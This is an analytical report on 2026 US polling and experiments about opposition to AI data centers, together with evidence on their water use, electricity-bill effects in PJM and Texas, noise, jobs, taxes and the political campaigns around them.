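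In Oregon, where data centers are also well established, the research firm DHM found in summer 2026 that two-thirds of voters supported temporarily blocking new data centers built for AI. VanderHart (2026) reports that nearly 75% opposed the tax breaks the state's data centers commonly receive. Support for a temporary block is different from the opposition Gallup measured, because a voter might want a pause for better rules and then accept a local project.

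### How much people know

Many Americans had heard little about data centers when Gallup called them. In January 2026, Pew Research Center found that 25% had heard or read a lot about them, 50% a little and 25% nothing at all. Many of those who had heard something still weren't sure what effects data centers have. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* (2026) gives these shares of all adults:

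| Effect on | Mostly bad | Mostly good | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% | 10% | 21% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% | 17% | 22% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 25% | 17% | 17% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 23% | 12% | 27% |

The rows add up to about 75% because Pew asked about the effects of data centers only if people had heard of them. If we include the people who hadn't, about half of Americans had no view, even a neutral one, on how data centers affect local tax revenue.

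Public knowledge of data centers probably grew during the year, but slowly. In June, Climate Power (2026) still concluded that voters overall weren't hearing much about them, although voters in areas with disputed projects were hearing more. CBS News found the same month that most Americans felt they didn't know a lot about data centers.

Opposition to data centers isn't limited to uninformed people. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative* (2026) reports that 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers considered them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. CBS News says that unfamiliarity adds to people's unease, but that people tend not to favor a local data center however much they feel they know. Neither result shows that learning about data centers turns people against them, since people who are already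 worried may read more about the subject. People who have heard a lot may also have heard false claims.

This lack of knowledge affects how to read a poll without a middle answer. Only 3% of Gallup's respondents gave no opinion. If the share who had heard nothing about data centers had fallen from 25% in January to 15% by the time of Gallup's interviews, at least 12% would have taken a position on something they hadn't heard of before the survey. Their reactions could still have been real, but they would have been reactions to the question's brief description of a building for AI in their area.

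Views formed that way should be easier to change, and Annenberg's repeat interviews suggest that many were. Opinions about local data centers were moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.55 between people's first and second answers, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Opinions about AI's effect on the country were more stable, with a correlation of 0.64.

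Gallup's 71% is best understood as the share of Americans who leaned against a local data center when an interviewer asked them to choose. Annenberg's 49% is closer to the share who already had an objection they wanted to express. Gallup's figure is probably more useful for predicting a referendum, because a ballot doesn't offer "neither" as an option. Annenberg's is the better guide to how many residents will oppose a proposal before either side has campaigned, though it too had passed 60% by the summer.

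## What experiments show about people's motives

Polls agree that most Americans lean against a local data center, but people's own accounts of why are hard to check. The accuracy of the reasons Gallup collected in April, for example, depends on how well people understand their own motives. Experiments avoid this problem by changing one detail of a question for a random part of the sample and comparing the answers. If fewer people oppose a data center that stores bank records than one that trains AI, then AI is part of the reason, even if those people would have cited water instead.

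### Four facilities within 10 miles

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute, which argues that US national security will depend on data centers, published the best-known experiment in November 2026. The researchers asked each person in a politically representative sample of 809 adults how they would feel about having one of four facilities, chosen at random, within 10 miles of home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill (Cole, 2026, *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*).

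The other three facilities each share something with a data center. A warehouse also makes people think of a big technology company, Amazon, but it uses fewer resources and employs more people. A nuclear plant also raises environmental concerns but isn't linked to big business. A landfill also takes up land, but it's obvious why a town needs one.

People liked the warehouse most, followed by the nuclear plant, the data center and the landfill. The order of the middle two matches Gallup's March survey, though in this experiment nobody had just answered a question about the other one. No respondent compared the two, although Cole writes that Americans would rather live by a nuclear plant than a data center. Each facility had only about 200 respondents, so a difference of less than about 10 points between two facilities could plausibly be due to chance.

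The researchers also asked how much the facility would benefit the respondent, the neighborhood, the town or city, the state and the country. People's willingness to accept a facility depended largely on how much they expected it to benefit their town, and they expected less from the data center than from any other facility, including the landfill. They expected a data center to benefit the country almost as much as a nuclear plant would. The data center was the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home.

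Respondents wrote down their thoughts as they decided. One in three people who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those who considered a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of that group, only about six people, were skeptical. With so few skeptics, the bigger problem for data centers was that most people didn't think of jobs at all. People who considered the nuclear plant focused on safety.

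Finally, people rated how opportunistic the company behind the facility would be, meaning whether it would break promises, alter facts or hurt the community to get ahead. Data center developers got the worst ratings and warehouse builders the best.

### Is the backlash not about data centers?

Cole's title says so, and a University of Virginia summary says that people who evaluate a proposed data center "are passing judgment on the AI industry at large." *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026) quotes the researcher Maura Austin as saying, "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers."

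The experiment can't separate dislike of AI from dislike of a building that uses a lot of power and employs few people. Random assignment shows that people react differently to a data center than to a warehouse, but the two buildings differ in jobs, electricity, water, appearance and their connection to AI, and no group considered a data center unrelated to AI.

Most of the findings fit the local-effects view just as well. People expected the nation to benefit and their town to get little, which, as Cole herself points out, is what usually produces NIMBYism. The low ratings for developers could reflect anger at AI companies or at the nondisclosure agreements and rushed approvals that residents complained about to Jasmine Sun. The researchers measured expected benefits and opportunism without randomly varying them, so someone who already disliked data centers for another reason could have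 rated them unfavorably on both.

Expected benefits don't fully explain people's preferences either. People expected more local benefit from the landfill than from the data center but still liked the landfill less, presumably because of the smell and the trucks.

The experiment does suggest that the opposition isn't a general revolt against Big Tech, since the building that people associate with Amazon was the most welcome of the four. Company ratings suggest a narrower distrust. In a December 2025 poll by Blue Rose Research, published by Climate Power, favorable opinions outnumbered unfavorable ones by 58 points for Google and 56 for Amazon. Net favorability was minus 7 for OpenAI and minus 22 for xAI, although many people hadn't heard enough about either to have an opinion.

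In its June survey, the institute asked people how far each of five factors had influenced their judgment: residents' quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and the development of AI. According to the University of Virginia, close to 80% of opponents considered all five, so by their own account AI played some part in their judgment. In Gallup's April follow-up, only 14% to 27% brought up negative views of AI or specific concerns about it unprompted, not counting fears of job loss.

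The truth is probably somewhere in between, because people often forget to mention a reason that matters to them, but will also say that almost anything a pollster lists has some influence on them. Supporters were about as likely as opponents to consider all five factors, so the survey shows that most people think about AI when they judge a data center, but not that thinking about AI turns them against it.

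### Changing one detail at a time

The simplest way to test AI's role is to mention AI to some people and not to others. When Change Research did this in April, mentioning AI raised national opposition by 4 points and hardly changed local opposition. But if people already assume that a new data center is for AI, they will have AI in mind even when the question doesn't mention it.

Naming a different purpose is a better way to remove it. In August, Public First asked about building more of several things in America, and ITIF published the results:

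| What to build more of | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% |
| Data centers for storing government data | 37% | 26% |
| Office space for a new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% |
| Data centers for training AI models | 31% | 33% |

Changing the purpose from banking and streaming to AI training raised opposition by 9 points and lowered support by 11. (ITIF says a majority supported the banking and streaming data centers, but support was 42%, a plurality.) Opposition rose more among Democrats, from 27% to 41%, than among Republicans, from 19% to 24%.

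Among the same respondents, 46% opposed a data center in their own community and 23% opposed a warehouse. If AI has the same effect locally as nationally, its 9 points would be about two fifths of that 23-point gap. This rough estimate would be too high if people picture an AI data center as much bigger than one for streaming, and too low if AI has made some people dislike all data centers, including those for streaming.

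The AI laboratory is an office that doesn't need cooling towers, so responses to it help show whether people object to AI itself. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 5 points for the laboratory and by 10 points for an ordinary office complex in people's own community. People usually object more to things close to home, so the laboratory should have had the larger margin if AI made no difference.

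Masley cites similar comparisons between AI data centers and traditional ones, and between a chip plant and an ordinary factory, but these are hard to check because the text of his essay doesn't name the poll. More people were unsure about the chip plant than about the ordinary factory, so unfamiliarity may be part of the explanation.

Other evidence on the AI label is weaker than it looks. Davis, in *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, reports that Republican support fell from 49% for a generic data center to 24% for one used for AI, based on a February poll by Echelon Insights. But the difference between those numbers isn't a fall in support, because the second question asked whether AI would make people more or less likely to support the project. A Republican who supported the project and didn't care about AI would be in the 49% but not in the 24%.

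A larger survey found that the AI label makes little difference on balance. Escalent's *Data Centers Have an AI Problem* (2026) reports that 26% of people would be more supportive of a local data center if they learned it supported AI, 25% would be less supportive, and 43% said it would make no difference. The 3,417 respondents lived in 13 states where companies are building the most data centers. They were predicting their own reactions, which people don't do very well, and the Public First results suggest that a data center's purpose matters more than they think.

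Pollsters have also kept AI in the question and varied the local effects. In POLITICO's January poll, opposition rose from 28% to almost 60% at a hypothetical $50 increase in costs, according to E&E News. This shows that people care about costs, but the same is true for nearly everything. E&E News also notes that in 2023 a majority would pay $1 a month to combat climate change, but only 36% would pay $40.

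Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) presents more results from the August survey. When people chose between data centers, water use mattered most, ahead of permanent jobs. All of the options were data centers, so someone who opposed every one because of AI could still prefer the one that used less water. The firm also found that people who think AI is bad for society are more negative about development in general, but the gap between them and everyone else is far wider for data centers. That is good evidence that their attitude to AI matters, because general pessimism would lower their support for warehouses about as much.

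### Putting water and power in context

Masley thinks big numbers without context alarm people. Caltech researchers happened to test this in December 2025 for *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey 2026). They told roughly 2,200 registered voters that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and an estimated 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month. A random third also learned that this much water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven typical golf courses for a month. Another third learned that the electricity would power 100,000 homes or one new aluminum smelter.

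The comparisons made little difference. More than 60% opposed a local data center whichever version they read, and over a quarter weren't sure. With about 750 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, but not a large one.

This result is evidence against the idea that context would calm people down, but it isn't conclusive, because 17 swimming pools and 100,000 homes may sound alarming too. A fairer test would compare the data center's water use with the surrounding county's, as Masley suggests. All three groups also read about the data center's consumption but not its benefits, which probably raised opposition in every group.

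### Opposition rose while opinions of AI stood still

Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Pew's measure of concern about AI has been similarly steady.

Growing hostility to AI therefore can't explain much of the rise, but people who already disliked AI could still account for it. Suppose 40 out of 100 people dislike AI, and 24 of those 40 oppose a local data center in March. After months of news about data centers, 36 of them do. Opposition has risen by 12 points, entirely among people who dislike AI, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

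Annenberg interviewed most of the same people twice, so its data could show whether those who were already negative about AI changed their views the most. The published results don't include that comparison, but they do show that people's use of AI in the first survey didn't predict their later opposition to data centers.

Heavy users of AI oppose local data centers nearly as much as non-users do. Among people who used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 60% opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of those who hadn't used it. Yet only 29% of the heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of the non-users.

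Annenberg's result is compatible with opinions of AI mattering a good deal. It found a 4-point gap in opposition between the two groups, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points after weighting. If expecting AI to be bad made a person 30 points more likely to oppose a data center, the 25-point difference in expectations between the groups would produce a gap of only 7 or 8 points. Heavy users may also be younger, and young adults are more opposed, which could narrow the gap. Clark and Halsey found a clearer difference, with moderate and heavy users 20% less likely to oppose a data center.

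The timing also doesn't fit the simplest version of the local-effects view, because few people can have had a data center built near them in four months. But people's beliefs about the effects did change. The share who told Pew that data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs rose by 12 points between January and August. This is consistent with Masley's account of publicity, although people who turn against data centers for some other reason may then start to believe that data centers raise their bills.

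A growing dislike of construction in general is unlikely to be the cause. In November 2025, about 40% of Americans supported a nearby data center and 32% opposed one, somewhat worse than the results for warehouses and car factories, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). By August 2026, opponents of local data centers outnumbered supporters by 20 points in the ITIF poll, but supporters of warehouses still outnumbered opponents by 21. When Public First asked about land with no other viable use, 49% preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred a data center, so the loss of farmland can't be the reason in that case.

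### Living near one barely matters

Pew found in April that living near an existing or planned data center has little effect on people's views, Axios reports. Opinions about the environment, energy costs and jobs were also similar wherever people lived, according to Fortune. This suggests that people don't oppose data centers because of what they have seen and heard of them. If they did, the neighbors should be the most hostile.

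This counts against simple NIMBYism, which also implies that opponents would accept a data center somewhere else. Most don't seem to. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people, 57% opposed a data center in their community, and even more, 64%, disagreed that building data centers rapidly was mainly a good thing, as Volcovici and Lange report. A person can want slower construction without wanting none, but they aren't only thinking of their own street. In survey results from Caltech, people who wanted a statewide ban outnumbered those who opposed one in every state except Wyoming and Alabama. (Some respondents didn't seem to realize that a national or state ban would also cover their county.)

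Most Virginia voters did not oppose data centers in 2023, even after years of living among them. By 2026, The Spokesman-Review reports, their comfort with a new one had fallen to about the level that a 2023 national poll found for nuclear plants. Whatever changed their minds happened after 2023, and opposition rose in the rest of the country too.

The nuisances could still be real despite Pew's finding. Most existing data centers are in urban areas, where someone a few miles away may never have noticed one. A family living 250 yards from the cooling fans could be furious without affecting a national average. Data centers also tend to be built in places that agreed to them, which may hide some of the effect of living nearby.

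Some harms also reach much farther than noise. The Virginia experiment asked about a facility within 10 miles. Nobody hears a data center from 10 miles away, but people that far apart often share an electric utility and sometimes a water supply. Distance does affect opinion about future sites, as Change Research found by asking about national, local and nearby construction. So NIMBYism probably adds to the opposition but isn't its main source.

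### What people say in meetings and on Reddit

People who speak at a zoning hearing or post online choose their own subject, without a pollster's prompting. Rauh and colleagues searched transcripts of local government meetings and found 1,707 meetings that discussed data centers. They labeled 128 ten-sentence passages by hand as examples for the language model that sorted the rest.

Land use, electricity, infrastructure, other utilities and water were the most common topics, each raised in roughly 25% to 40% of the meetings. Noise and traffic came up in 10% to 15%. Speakers were most negative about air quality and most positive about economic development. These results fit the local-effects view, but the model's list of topics didn't include AI itself, so a three-minute speech on the dangers of AI would hardly have shown up in them. Hearings also discourage such speeches, because a zoning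 board can more easily reject a project over traffic than over what the computers will be used for.

Officials may not like data centers, even though the study found them more favorable than residents, who were critical. CLOSUP's *Respondent's support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*, from a policy center at the University of Michigan, reports that 55% of Michigan's local officials opposed a large data center in or near their community and 13% supported one. City officials were about evenly split, while 63% of township officials were opposed. In the companion question, CLOSUP's *Residents support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*, 74% of officials thought most of their residents were opposed, and 2% thought most were supportive. Officials who sound positive in a meeting may just be presenting a proposal, or they may work in a place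 that wants a data center.

For *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) studied 798 Reddit posts about data centers and their 102,328 comments, from more than a decade ending in January 2026. Two people with engineering backgrounds agreed on rules for judging a post's stance, and a language model applied them. It classified 246 posts as against data centers, 96 as in favor, and the rest as taking no side. Posts against data centers drew 8.5 times as many comments as posts in favor, but the researchers didn't classify the comments, some of which may have defended data centers.

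The researchers then used software to group the opposing posts by argument. Roughly 43% were about water and power use, 34% about secrecy and disputed approvals, 13% about political efforts such as a national pause, and 8% about who profits and who pays. No group was mainly about disliking AI.

The method made that result more likely. One rule counted any post that raised concerns about resources, costs or health as opposition, but no rule mentioned complaints about AI. The software also grouped the model's short explanations of its own labels instead of the posts themselves. Some posts were about Canada.

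The most popular posts were less local. Their leading phrases came from three news stories: Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause, a Wyoming data center that would use five times as much power as the state's residents, and the head of IBM doubting that spending on AI data centers would pay off. "Big tech" and "tech companies" became distinctive phrases only in the last two months of the study. The data end before most of the 2026 rise in opposition, so they can't show whether that shift continued.

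### What each view has to concede

Masley and others who emphasize local effects have to accept that AI makes a data center less popular, by about 9 points in the best available comparison. They also have to accept that people who think AI is bad for society dislike data centers more than their general pessimism would predict, and to explain why people who live near data centers aren't more hostile than everyone else. Masley can explain this because he thinks most people learned about the effects from the news, but someone who thinks opposition comes from firsthand experience can't.

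Timing is a harder problem for those who see a revolt against AI. They can say that news about data centers gave people who already disliked AI something to oppose, but then the news explains the rise in opposition, and dislike of AI explains only who was ready to respond to the news. Merchant, who sees a broader revolt against technology companies, also has to explain why warehouses, Google and Amazon are popular.

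The Virginia finding that acceptance depends on local benefits is somewhat encouraging for the industry. But Clark and Halsey's experiment suggests that putting water and power use in context won't persuade many people by itself.

A better experiment would vary AI and local costs separately. Researchers could describe a building of the same size at the same distance to everyone, and randomly vary two things: whether it trains AI or stores bank and hospital records, and whether it comes with an enforceable guarantee on electric bills, water and noise. The main views predict different results:

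- If local effects are the main motive, the guarantee should greatly reduce opposition, and the purpose should matter little.
- If AI is the main motive, the purpose should matter a lot, and opposition to the AI version should stay high even with the guarantee.
- If people put up with local costs only when they value what a building is for, the purpose should matter much more without the guarantee than with it.

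With 4,000 people, 1,000 per version, the experiment could measure the overall effect of the building's stated purpose to within about 3 points. The third prediction compares two differences, so its margin would be about 6 points. Afterward, the researchers would need to ask people what they thought the building was for and whether they believed the guarantee, because the stated purpose would make no difference to someone who assumes that every data center runs AI, and the guarantee would make no difference to someone who assumes that every developer lies.

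Researchers in Germany have already used a related method, the conjoint experiment. People choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so a single survey can test many features. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* used this method and also tested whether reminding people about digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own data and computing, would increase their support for building data centers. The reminder increased support only marginally.

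## Whether the feared local costs are real

Opponents of data centers can have mixed motives and still be right about the costs. In Gallup's April follow-up, they raised complaints ranging from water and electric bills to noise and lost farmland, and the evidence supports some of these much better than others.

### Water

Data centers strain water supplies in some places, mainly where the local system is small and the summers are hot. The fear is mostly mistaken when applied to the whole country. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, project that data centers will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030 if they stay as water-intensive as they were in 2024. That is 0.6% to 1.1% of what US public water systems withdraw. Their share of the water consumed is higher, at 4% to 7%, because they evaporate about 75% of what they take in. Other customers consume about 12% and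 return the rest as wastewater.

The annual total is a poor guide to how much water a town must be able to supply, though. Data centers that cool by evaporation use the most water on the hottest days, and their peak daily use is often six times the average. The Congressional Research Service's figure of 190,000 gallons a day for a 100-megawatt site is an average, so the same site might need more than a million gallons on a hot August day. The utility needs enough pipes, pumps and treatment capacity for that day, when its other customers are probably using the most water too.

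Supplying the 6 million gallons of water a day requested for a proposed data center in Newton County, Georgia, could have used up the county's whole surplus. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the water authority said. A Wisconsin town with less than 2 million gallons a day to spare received a request for 1.2 million, and the developer paid over $100 million for upgrades. Money doesn't always solve the problem quickly. One data center in Indiana may not get its full allocation of 8 million gallons a day until 2031.

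*Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) checked 4,147 US data center locations and found that nearly 75% face water stress for at least one month a year and 12% face it all year. These figures describe conditions at each location, not how much water the data center uses. For example, a data center in Arizona that cools with air adds little to the local shortage.

Developers often answer complaints about water use by promising "closed-loop" cooling, but the term can mislead people. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes a common design with three loops. The first takes heat from the computers, the second carries it to a chiller, and the third releases it outdoors. The first two can be sealed while the third sends its water through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates. To find out whether a data center will lose water this way, residents should ask how it releases heat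 outdoors.

A dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, avoids the evaporation. Some AI chips tolerate warm coolant, which can make dry cooling more practical. If the coolant can be as warm as 45°C (113°F), a dry cooler can cool the chips without a chiller until the air outside reaches about 40°C (104°F).

Generating the extra electricity that dry cooling needs on hot days can also use water, because many power plants evaporate water. The Congressional Research Service's average for data centers works out to about 80 gallons on site per megawatt-hour. Coal plants in most regions use roughly 300 to 640 gallons per megawatt-hour generated, according to figures in *Balancing Bits and Drops*. Plants like these can use far more water than the data center they supply. In such cases, *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) finds that the choice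 of cooling matters less to total water use. The choice still matters to the town because the power plant may be in a different river basin, as *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) points out.

Whether a study counts power plants is one reason published estimates disagree so much. Masanet reviewed 31 studies and found that the choices their authors made could change a US estimate about 24-fold. He also counted English-language news stories that mentioned data centers and water. There were about 8,000 in 2021, more than 24,000 in 2025 and more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026 alone. That helps Masley's explanation of the backlash, which had trouble with timing, since the surge in coverage came in the same months as the surge in opposition. (Some of those stories were presumably about the opposition.)

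### Electric bills through 2024

Data centers probably didn't raise the average American household's electric rates before 2025, and they may have lowered them a little. They can push rates either way, because their purchases help pay for existing wires and power plants but can also force a utility to build expensive new ones.

In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) work out that added demand should lower electricity rates if the cost of generating one more unit of power, plus the cost of keeping enough capacity in reserve, is below the current average cost. They think this was true nearly everywhere in the years they studied, partly because new power plants had been getting cheaper.

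Developers look for states with cheap power, so a simple comparison could make data centers seem to lower electric rates when they had only followed low ones. To get around this, the researchers used the federal highway plan of 1947. Data centers tend to locate near fiber-optic cables, which tend to run along interstates, and the 1947 planners could not have chosen routes based on electric rates in 2024. If states with more planned highway have both more data centers and lower rates, after adjusting for population and economic output, the data centers are a plausible cause of the lower rates.

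By this method, data centers lowered the average household's rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. That figure uses an effect estimated from 2015–2024 data. The estimate from 2019–2024 alone implies a drop of about 3%. Ordinary comparisons over time within each state found almost no effect.

The method has weak points. Highways could affect electric rates in other ways, for example by attracting factories, and in the main estimate the link between planned highways and data centers is weaker than economists like. Watten also works for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities. It is safer to conclude that data centers haven't raised rates than that they have cut them. Virginia is a useful check because data centers use over 20% of the state's electricity, and its rates rose about as fast as the national average.

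Other research mostly agrees. Rhodium Group finds that growth in electricity demand has gone along with lower prices nationally. But a Georgia Tech working paper, cited in E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), found a small average increase in rates in some counties after their first data center arrived.

Bills did go up in these years. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a review supported by Google's philanthropic arm, finds that prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. Much of the increase had local causes. Wildfire costs add roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in California, and repairs after the 2024 winter storms cost a typical Central Maine Power household about $20 a month. A resident who sees a higher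 bill and a new data center in the same year can easily blame the data center for an increase that had other causes.

### What changed in PJM

The complaint that data centers raise electricity bills has been true since June 2025 in PJM, the power market that covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions, normally three years ahead, in which power plants bid for payments in return for being available when demand peaks. All winning plants get the same price, so a modest increase in expected demand can raise the payments to every one of them, including those that have run for decades.

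The price in PJM's capacity auctions rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. In the three auctions since, it has been between $325 and $334, and it would have been higher without a temporary cap, according to a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026). The average electric bill in New Jersey rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, partly because of these auctions.

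Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors PJM's market for abuses, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction to data centers, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total over the last four auctions (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). Customers won't pay all of that, because some suppliers have their own power plants or separate contracts, which protect them from the auction price (PJM, 2026).

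The monitor's figures also make it possible to estimate the cost to one household:

- In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour.
- Without the effect of data centers on the capacity auctions, it would have cost $103.40.
- The difference is about $11.11, or 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay 0.9 × $11.11, or about $10 a month.

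The $10 figure assumes that the whole cost reaches the household, which it won't where a utility has its own plants. But it also leaves out any effect data centers have on transmission or the price of the electricity itself (Utility Dive, 2026). It is only part of the recent increase. Wholesale power cost $38 more per megawatt-hour than in the first half of 2025, with $23 of that from energy prices, which spiked in January, and $13 from capacity costs for all customers, including data centers.

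The monitor attributed $6.5 billion in charges from the December 2025 auction to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that was for ones that hadn't been built but might be running by mid-2027, Utility Dive reports. If developers finish only half to 60% of their projects on time, as Goldman Sachs expected for the near term, households will be paying to reserve power for many unfinished data centers. In November 2026, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it took data centers out of the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

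High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, which would eventually bring prices down, but so far this has mostly not happened. Lahvis and colleagues report that the last two auctions fell short of PJM's reserve target and that most of the extra money went to existing plants. Equipment shortages and slow permits keep new plants from opening quickly. Watten and colleagues warn that constraints like these could reverse their result, and their data end five months before the first high-priced year began.

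Texas households may be the next to pay more for electricity because of data centers. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of 371 projects announced in the state, which would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $15 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month. Developers probably won't build everything they have announced, so the real effect should be smaller.

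About two thirds of that increase came from wholesale prices and a third from transmission charges. A company that promises to pay for its own grid connection would therefore leave most of the increase in place. In the model, letting companies build new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents, which suggests that promises to bring new power would help households more.

### The 267% figure

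The claim that data centers raised electric bills by 267% confuses wholesale prices with household prices. Bloomberg compared wholesale prices at thousands of points on the grid and found that they rose by up to 267% near data centers between April 2020 and April 2025. Within a day or two, Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025) described this as an increase in "power costs." *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026), PolitiFact's check of Senator Elizabeth Warren's version of the claim, explains that the figure reveals little about household bills.

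The figure is for the locations where Bloomberg found the largest increases, and prices elsewhere rose much less. The starting month also exaggerates the change, because April 2020 was the first full month of pandemic lockdowns, when demand for electricity was unusually low. The figure also includes the effects of everything else that raised prices over those five years.

Supply makes up about 30% to 50% of a typical household bill, and the rest is mostly for wires and taxes. Even if a utility had passed on the entire 267% increase to a household at one of those points, the bill would have risen by 80% to 134%. In practice, utilities spread wholesale costs over all their customers.

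Average US residential electricity prices actually rose by 42% in five years. The increase was 94% in Washington, D.C., and 74% in Maryland, both in the PJM grid region, but it was also 73% in Maine, where storms and aging wires contributed heavily. PolitiFact rated Warren's claim "Mostly False." That rating seems fair, although a Maryland resident who concluded from the claim that data centers were raising their bill would have been right.

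### Noise, air, land and property values

Noise is a real problem, but mostly for people who live close by. Cooling fans can run day and night, and sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If a data center produces 55 decibels at 100 yards, it will produce about 43 at 400 yards and around 30 at a mile. Sound from a long wall of fans fades more slowly at first, and wind can carry it farther. Saline Township's settlement sets a limit of 55 decibels, but how much that protects people depends on where the noise is measured. Standard decibel readings also give little weight to low frequencies, so a deep hum can meet the limit and still keep people awake.

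Whether a data center pollutes the air depends mainly on where it gets its power. A backup diesel generator might run 50 hours a year for tests and short outages. A gas turbine that powers the computers directly could run for most of the 8,760 hours in a year, exposing neighbors to its exhaust nearly all the time. Musk's data center in Memphis is the well-known example of a site with turbines, but such sites may become more common. Han and colleagues report that operators are increasingly building gas-fired plants on site because the grid can't supply power fast enough. The White House pledge could add slightly to the pollution if it leads companies to run backup generators during power shortages.

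Residents also complain about the loss of farmland. If all 1,500 or so planned data centers took 500 acres of farmland each, which is surely too high, they would use 750,000 acres, less than 0.1% of the country's roughly 880 million acres of farmland. But 575 acres is a big part of the view in a township like Saline, and land used for a data center is unlikely to be farmed again.

Property values are harder to judge. Noise and an ugly view should lower the price of the nearest houses, while higher tax revenue could raise prices across the town by paying for schools or keeping other taxes down. Comparing today's prices near data centers with prices farther away can't isolate these effects, because developers often choose cheap land or sites near highways and power lines, where houses already sold for less. A fair test would track the prices of similar houses at different distances from before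 the developer's announcement until after the data center opened. Without that evidence, the general claim that data centers ruin a town's property values is unproven, though it is reasonable for a resident to fear for the value of a house 250 yards away.

### Jobs and taxes

Supporters most often cite jobs, but they are mostly mistaken if they mean permanent ones, because most of the work ends when the building is done. If a $6 billion project like the one proposed in Festus, Missouri, created 300 permanent jobs, that would be $20 million of investment per job. A town that wants steady employment could get more of it from almost any factory of that price.

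Tax revenue is a better argument, at least for the local government. A data center is extremely valuable property and houses no children for local schools to teach. The growth in property tax revenue around Quincy, Washington, is consistent with this. Companies can also pay for things that towns would otherwise have to finance themselves. One technology company has committed up to $400 million to public water systems around its new data centers in Louisiana, according to Han and colleagues.

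The state's side of the deal often looks worse, because many states waive the sales tax on the computers, which can cost more than the building. Suppose $4 billion of a $6 billion project goes to computers and the state would normally charge 6%. The exemption is then worth $240 million, or $800,000 for each of 300 permanent jobs, and the company may claim it again when it replaces the computers several years later. The state loses that revenue only if the company would have come without the exemption. Officials seldom know whether it would have, and most states with data center subsidies don't disclose who gets them, so residents can't easily check.

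The county where a data center is built keeps the property tax, but customers across PJM, the regional grid, share the higher price of capacity. A town in PJM that rejects a data center gives up the tax revenue, and its residents still pay higher electric bills if the developer builds two counties over.

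## The midterm campaigns, ballot measures and building bans

Gallup published its poll in May 2026 and predicted that new proposals for data centers would lead to grassroots activism and legal challenges. It also said the issue could matter in that year's elections, and that politicians who favored a data center in their area were probably taking a risk. Activism and lawsuits followed, and on November 3 voters in dozens of towns restricted or banned data centers. It is much less certain whether any politician lost an election because of the issue.

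### How campaigners used the 71%

Senator Bernie Sanders cited Gallup's figure to argue that the public was on his side against Congress and the technology industry's political money. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers in late March, a week after Gallup finished its interviews. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction* (2026). Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he refused to help hand China the lead in AI.

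Gallup asked only about a data center in people's own area, so the 71% doesn't measure support for the moratorium Sanders proposed. Milltown Partners asked about a moratorium in May and found 49% in favor and 16% against.

Demand Progress, a campaign group, cited the figure in a petition to Congress. The group accurately described the result as opposition to data centers in people's own communities, but then concluded that Americans reject a "money grab" by billionaires, which Gallup hadn't asked about.

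Webull reports that by August, Sanders was citing Heatmap's newer figure of 75% and reminding people that critics had called him "radical" five months earlier. Gallup and Heatmap used different methods, so the 4-point difference isn't evidence that opposition rose.

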